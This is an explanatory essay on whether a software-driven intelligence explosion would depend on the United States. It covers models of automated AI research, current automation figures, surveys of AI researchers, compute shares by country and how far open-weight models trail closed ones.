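# Does a software-driven path to superintelligence depend on the United States?

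## What a software-driven intelligence explosion is, and what it could mean to need a country

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, each improvement makes them better at that work, and AI progress speeds up sharply without needing more or better chips. Some writers call it a software singularity. It is one proposed route to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has seen one happen, but AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

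OpenAI and its closest rivals are American companies. Would a software-driven intelligence explosion have to begin in the United States, or would it happen anyway, perhaps later, if the United States slowed down or stayed out? The answer depends on how the process would work and on what it means for such a process to need a country.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity could also design a better machine than people could. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and points out that it relies on the design step being repeatable. The first system builds a second, which builds a third, each better at designing machines than the one before.

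### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of how such an explosion could happen with software alone. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do everything an AI researcher does at a computer: propose a change to the way a model learns, write the code, run the test, read the result and decide what to try next. To estimate how many copies the company could run at once, Chan and colleagues start with the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that OpenAI alone can generate each day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to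 eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce equal to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that the leading companies employ. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do.

This workforce then looks for improvements, such as ways to train or run a model with less computing power, or better artificial data to train on. The company puts the improved system to work on the next round. If the system needs less computing power to run, the same chips can run more copies of it. If it is more capable, each copy does better research. Either way, the company gets more research done without hiring people or buying chips, and the next improvement should come sooner.

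Software can improve faster than hardware because a company can deploy an improved model almost at once. With a better chip design, a factory has to make the chips, and then somebody has to build and power a data centre for them, which takes years. AI systems already help to design chips, so hardware has a feedback loop too, but it is far slower.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without setting off an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI that improves AI would be different because machines would do more of the work. When people do most of the steps, a better tool speeds up only a small part of the process. As AI systems take over more steps, each advance speeds up more of the process.

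Several things work against this acceleration. Easy discoveries run out. Experiments need compute (the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test ideas), and its supply barely grows in this scenario. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay all the others. Data may run short in fields such as biology, where a model can't check its answers as quickly as in mathematics or coding. Some steps also take time. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more.

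### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether the loop accelerates depends on a race between a growing workforce and ideas that get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the race with an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much a model can do with a given amount of compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves over time.
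- E is effective research labour, human or automated.
- λ (lambda) describes the payoff from extra labour. At λ = 1, twice the labour gives twice the speed. Below 1 it gives less than twice, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With labour fixed at β = 1, the percentage growth rate of A halves every time A doubles.

E depends on hiring while people do the research, and on A once research is fully automated. If new software halves the computing power needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues also assume this proportionality for improvements that make each system more capable, but call the assumption "potentially questionable" in that case.

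Substituting E = kA into the equation, with k a constant, gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes ideas harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. These two effects are usually compared using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, progress under fully automated research accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

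In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's 2025 central estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes roughly 4.5 months, the time in which recent software progress alone doubles training efficiency.

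| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 11 | 2.3× |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14 | 3.9× |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16 | 6.6× |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17 | 11.4× |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what originally took a year takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. After the third doubling, an outsider would see progress at a little over twice its starting pace, about six months before it reached ten times that starting pace.

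The 17 months are counted from full automation, which has not happened yet. The example also starts at today's pace of progress, so it leaves out any jump in speed that might come when millions of automated researchers start work.

A λ of 1.40 may be too high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, although more researchers are supposed to get in each other's way. Ord, describing the same equation, caps λ at 1 for that reason. If λ is 1 and β falls with it, so that r stays at 1.39, progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. So r is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but calculating how quickly requires the separate values of λ and β.

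### How far to trust the number

The evidence for an r above 1 is suggestive but weak. The central estimates for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Each interval should contain the true value with 90% probability, and two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop fades. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 0.73, each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the one before, and full automation produces a burst of progress that fades.

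Chan and colleagues argue that the estimates may be too high. The data come from years in which compute grew very quickly alongside software, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. If the stock of chips were fixed, r could therefore be lower than the historical record suggests.

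They also give reasons to think the estimates are too low. Most of the estimates count only improvements to the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later training and the tools that surround a model. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can match one genius. Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which is a crude proxy. Their estimates also concern the efficiency of training, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the efficiency of running the models. Finally, economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows how well they hold at the rates in the table.

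If the series in the example continued forever, it would add up to just under 19 months, at which point software quality would become infinite. Nobody expects that to happen. Physical limits are the obvious objection, but Ord raises a further one. The equation treats improvement as continuous, while real AI systems improve in steps, and each step takes one "generation time", Ord's term for the time needed to go once around the loop. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the gain from each step. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but software quality remains finite at every date.

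This matters for the worked example because its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run now takes months. For the example to hold, training would have to become much quicker, a single run would have to deliver several doublings, or most of the gains would have to come from upgrading a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues mention quicker training and later upgrades as possible workarounds but say it is unclear how far either can go. An r of 1.39 is therefore decent evidence that fully automated research could accelerate for a while, but much weaker evidence for the 17-month figure.

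### How much of the research AI does already

The companies' own figures for 2026 show that AI does most of the coding, a growing part of the research and little of the decision-making. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. A better indicator may be the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic puts this share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

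Claude is strongest where somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the same small piece of training code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had agents (AI systems that work through a task by themselves) research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

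OpenAI describes a similar situation in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. But people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

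None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. The best attempt to measure this comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

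Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The finding bears on an earlier dispute about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff guessed that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times more uplift than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold gain and offers a guess that labour about five times as fast would be enough to double the pace. A doubling within months fits Redwood's estimate better than Anthropic's, unless the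 help that staff get from AI grew enormously over the summer.

Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold. Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that week only that it "may imminently meet" it. An intelligence explosion has to keep accelerating on software alone, so a company that moves twice as fast with thousands of human staff and a growing supply of chips is not yet in one. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

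### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about whether the loop will lead to explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, conducted in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often citing compute as the constraint.

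The split was mostly between researchers at the leading companies, who tended to see a clear path of small improvements, and academics, who more often saw obstacles that only a new idea would remove. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field, so a model has little to learn from.

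Company researchers said they had watched confident objections fail year after year. Sceptics answered that firms that rely on investors' money have reasons to exaggerate. That suspicion has persisted since the interviews. Scientific American reports that in 2026 Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, described the big AI companies as jumping on a self-improvement "hype train".

The sample is small and not random. Of the 182 people invited, those who accepted may care more about the subject than most. The interviews took place before nearly all the automation described above, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

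Participants in Field and colleagues' study who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented", more interested in earning money than in automating research. If that were true across the industry, American companies might reach an intelligence explosion first partly because they are the ones trying to automate research. However, Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative, and attitudes can change much faster than the supply of chips.

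### Four claims about the United States

The statement that an intelligence explosion "depends on the United States" can mean at least four things:

- Location: it would start in the United States.
- Timing: it would come later without the United States.
- Necessity: it could not happen without the United States.
- Desirability: it would go better if the United States led.

Someone could expect a laboratory in San Francisco to fully automate AI research in 2028 and a laboratory in Beijing to do the same in 2029, using its own staff and chips it already has. This person accepts the location claim but rejects necessity. Even strong evidence that American companies are ahead would not help settle this person's disagreement with someone who thinks the Beijing laboratory would never automate AI research.

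The timing claim is hard to pin down because the one-year lag in the example assumes the American laboratory is at work. Without the Americans, the laboratory in Beijing would need longer than a year if it learns from American publications or trains on the outputs of American models, and about a year if it gains nothing from them. The necessity claim also needs a time limit. "Could not happen within five years" is a serious proposition about chips and talent, but "could not happen ever" is close to impossible to defend for a technology that rests on software and published science.

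If no explosion can happen without the United States, then the United States can prevent one by declining to take part, a conclusion that people who think the country is necessary don't always draw. If one can happen without it, an American halt would delay the explosion and might give someone else the lead. Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory alone would simply change who leads, so it wants a pause that covers several laboratories in several countries.

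Desirability is a judgement about values and governments, and it doesn't follow from the other three. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that the prospect might tempt rivals to strike first. Readers who agree about where the explosion would start may still disagree about whether the United States should have that lead or no state should.

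"The United States" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a government, a set of companies or a territory. The government can restrict exports, require tests or order a halt, but the companies build the models, and their interests differ from the government's. When Field and colleagues asked what would happen if a company kept a model that could do research to itself, one researcher at a leading company predicted that "the FBI would raid them". The territory holds data centres, power stations and people, some of whom could leave.

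An AI developer can be owned in one country and based in another. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to the American company Alphabet, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it under the United Kingdom, where it has its headquarters. If its London researchers set off an intelligence explosion using chips in a third country, the explosion would happen outside the United States but under American ownership. An American law covering only data centres in the United States would not have stopped it, but an order binding Alphabet wherever it operates might have.

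## Where advanced AI is developed today

The United States hosts about 70% of the world's AI compute, and American companies build the most capable models. China is second in both, with roughly 10% of the compute and models that trail the best American ones by a few months. Other countries have money, data center sites and researchers, but none has a company building the most capable models, unless Google DeepMind is counted as British.

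These figures depend on what is counted. A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. Public rankings of models leave out those that the leading companies have built but not released.

### Counting the chips

Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit reflects only rated speed, and a chip's real usefulness also depends on the work it does. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

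The most recent count, published in October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, measures compute by location. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, used customs records and data on China's own production to trace where AI chips had gone since 2022. They estimated that 72% of the compute ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in the rest of the world.

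China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and Google at about 25%. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

An older count covers only large clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on the same job. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%.

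| What the count covers | Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips by location | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |
| Large clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The 72% and the 71% cover different sets of chips. The Colossus data centres in Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, count only toward the 72%, because xAI isn't one of the five big owners. A Google data centre in Europe would count only toward the 71%.

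Estimates of China's share vary by a factor of three, partly because the count by owner leaves out chips smuggled into the country. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, would raise the Chinese share from just over 5% to nearly 9%, close to the customs-based figure.

The 15% figure is harder to explain. It is older, and China's share has shrunk over time. It also covers only verified clusters. US Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little about China's computing sites is public. But China's share could still be too high if the data miss a larger proportion of the chips elsewhere. About 10% is probably the best single figure for the compute inside China, though it could easily be off by a few percentage points.

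China's share of the world's AI compute looks larger when measured in electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts, compared with about 5% in H100-equivalents. This implies that Chinese-owned chips use more than twice as much electricity per unit of rated compute as the world average. A Chinese data centre may therefore provide much less compute than an American one with the same power capacity.

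### Chips in one country and users in another

Some of the compute that Chinese companies use is in neither China nor the United States. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed owns the chips in its Malaysian data centres, and Chinese companies use them.

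As of April 2026, American export controls restricted sales of advanced chips, mainly to China, but generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad. Epoch AI notes restrictions on some uses and on customers under sanctions. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The Gulf states have the opposite arrangement, in which American companies use data centers abroad. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt campus and operate it with several American companies. In its 2025 list of planned clusters, Epoch AI names OpenAI as the user of a one-gigawatt part called Stargate UAE. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished campus will have the computing power of 20 million H100 chips around 2030, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

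If the campus opens at that size, the Emirates' national share will rise sharply, but control will be divided. The Emirati government could cut off the electricity. The American government could block new chips or give orders to the American companies, and OpenAI would decide which models run on its part of the campus. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where the activity takes place, and say that neither one alone gives a government control. By their count, companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam hold one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four.

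The United States could inspect or switch off the 72% of the world's compute that is on its own soil. The 71% is a rough guide to how much it could reach through orders to American owners. Neither figure indicates who is using the chips or for what.

### Which companies use the compute

The companies that build the leading models mostly don't own their chips. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, among others, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google owns more compute than any other company, but about half of what it uses for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and services such as advertising use another part. It isn't clear that Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

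Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the frontier divisions of Google and Meta, these companies probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. These estimates are more tentative than Epoch AI's counts of chips sold, because disclosures about power or spending don't show exactly which chips a company is running.

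Chinese companies together owned a little over a million H100-equivalents, just over 5% of the total and less compute than OpenAI alone used. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would bring China roughly level with OpenAI. But China's compute is spread across Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many others, while OpenAI can direct its compute as a single company.

The largest American and Chinese sites are as unequal as the two countries' totals. The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which now belongs to Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, run by Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. In Indiana, Amazon's Project Rainier campus provided Anthropic with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of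 the older Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The supplier, xAI, develops rival models, so an American company that can pay has access even to competitors' chips.

Compute may also become concentrated in fewer companies even if national shares don't change. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world total roughly tripled each year. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep outgrowing the total by the same margin. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to continue that smoothly, since spending on chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

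### How far other models trail

The best American models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer or a cloud partner. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Most measurements of China's lag, the number of months a follower takes to match what the leader could already do, therefore compare open-weight models with closed ones. Amazon's open-weight Ergo and Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max are exceptions to this national pattern.

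*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. It measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became downloadable on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China's lead over the United States in open models is about as long as its lag behind America's closed ones.

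Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can reason about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on its own cybersecurity tests in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

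| What the test measures | Published | Open-weight models tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many benchmarks combined (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Many benchmarks combined (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | The best since January | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
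| Visual reasoning about furniture (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | Several | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Timing explains part of the spread. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. Barry's estimate came out on 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service. AISI later tested the new model on three simulated networks and found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The lag between the two models is about four months if measured from launch to launch, or five if measured to the public release of Kimi's weights. AISI judges that the gap in cybersecurity has stayed broadly the same since July.

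The measured lag also depends on the starting date and the index. Raschka counts from the day the weights came out, but customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot twelve days earlier, when it was 52 days behind. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 at launch on a second Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher.

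Old benchmarks can also hide the gap between leaders and followers, because a test can't separate them once both score near the top. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to use one set for models of all periods.

AISI's July results suggest that the length of the task matters most. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell back further. It was five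 months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model even when it was released.

Automated AI research also consists of long tasks, so the longer lag may be more relevant. The evidence for this is thin. AISI tested models on only a few simulated networks, couldn't tell whether they stalled because they lacked hacking skill or planning ability, and warns against applying the results to other abilities. None of the tests in the table measures how well a model does AI research.

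The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which overlaps with the interval of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, released the same week. A difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag may therefore mean very little.

All of these comparisons use models that the public can try, and Raschka points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI, for instance, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, so a lag counted from the release date would have left those months out. Chinese companies can also hold models back, so public figures understate China's lag only if American companies wait longer before releasing. American companies probably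 do wait longer at present, because they have stronger models that they haven't released. The model that matters for an intelligence explosion is the one a company's own researchers use, and outsiders can't reliably date it.

A developer can also be short of chips even when its models' scores lag by only a short time. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot then planned to release the weights so that other organisations could run the model on their own chips. Some of those chips are American. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models including Kimi and DeepSeek, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

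Hosting of this kind gives customers access to a model, but it doesn't give Moonshot chips to run automated researchers or test their ideas. Even if Moonshot's model were only three months behind Anthropic's, Moonshot might be able to run far fewer copies of it.

### Revenue and investment

American companies also earn far more from AI. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion by August.

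Much of this money goes into chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The big American cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. The American lead in compute therefore depends partly on investors and customers continuing to pay, and they could stop much faster than China could build chip factories.

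The tenfold gap in revenue probably overstates the gap in how much the two countries' companies can invest. Alibaba can fund AI from its other businesses, as Google and Meta do, and some Chinese companies earn money from AI indirectly through cloud services and advertising. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also reached scores close to the frontier on far smaller budgets than OpenAI's, though some of their performance may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

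### Models and researchers by country

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models for advances in performance, historical importance or citations. A model can qualify without being close to the best in the world, so these counts make China look closer to the United States than it is in compute and are a poor measure of the frontier.

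A model's nationality is also hard to define. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where an institution employs at least one author of the paper introducing it. Under that rule the United Kingdom has only one model, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. Epoch AI's data on open and closed models also lists DeepMind's Gemini models as American.

China leads the world in the number of AI papers, in citations and in patents granted, although US patents have more impact. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. However, companies now produce more than 90% of notable models, and three of the most advanced, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Counts of papers therefore miss much of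 the research most relevant to automating AI development, and they probably miss more of it in the United States than in China, where the leading companies still publish their models' weights.

The United States is home to more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but it is attracting far fewer new ones. Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Most of those who came earlier are still there, so the decline will take years to show up fully in the total. The figure covers the whole field, while the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers and can offer enormous pay. The decline could therefore barely affect these companies for a while, but still shrink the pool from which they recruit later.

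If AI systems take over most research, the number of human researchers will matter less. Until then, a country that wants to start an intelligence explosion needs some people who know how to build frontier models, though perhaps not many. DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that China has enough of these people to stay within months of the leaders.

### Europe, Asia outside China, Canada and the Gulf

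Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. The capacity of its sites, which are mostly in the Nordic countries today, should reach about two gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, when France would have the most. Because other regions are building too, Europe's share of world compute would peak at 8% in 2028 and fall back to just over 5%. These numbers assume that developers build most of the projects they have announced, which is optimistic for any list of planned data centres.

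France's most important developer is Mistral, the intended user of a planned one-gigawatt campus with close to 500,000 chips, which the United Arab Emirates is helping to fund. Britain has DeepMind's London staff and AISI, a government body that can test frontier models itself. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head of population.

South Korea is the strongest producer of models outside the two leaders. LG's research arm made four of the country's five notable models of 2025. South Korea also has more AI patents per head than any other country, and investors have proposed a three-gigawatt data center there that could cost $35 billion. Japan, once a leader in supercomputers, now has only a marginal share of large AI clusters, as do Germany and France. Like Taiwan and the Netherlands, Japan matters to AI mainly because of its role in the chip supply chain.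 Canada produced one notable model in 2025 and has plans for two data centers, of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have together announced about 8.5 gigawatts of capacity. India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil bring the total to almost 24 gigawatts. That is more than Europe's projected capacity for 2031, but only about 6% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts worldwide. In that forecast, the United States still has a little under 70% of the world's compute in 2031, and China has about 15%.

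## The view that the United States will be first and must be

Many people who expect the United States to reach superintelligence first also think that it must. These are separate beliefs, and a person can hold one without the other. The first rests on facts about chips, companies and dates, and the second on what an American lead would achieve. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an American company to get there first but would most like nobody to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must win, and fears that it will squander its lead.

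### The forecast

In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project explains why its scenario keeps China three to six months behind the United States through 2028, by which time it expects AI to have taken over AI research. Many readers thought this underestimated China, but the group argues that compute is the deciding factor.

It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. In 2025 Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made each unit of compute about 60% more expensive for them. The group therefore expected the fivefold gap to last through 2027.

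The group thinks a fivefold gap in compute is compatible with a lag of only three to six months because progress depends on the compute inside a single project, and both countries divide theirs among many companies. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. A government that pooled its companies' chips could do much better than its national share suggests.

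The scenario makes a generous assumption about China. The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects in 2026, and by 2027 a single national project has two-thirds of China's chips, or 10% of the world total. The United States merges almost none of its projects, but its leading company still grows to 15–20% of the world total, which gives it one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese project.

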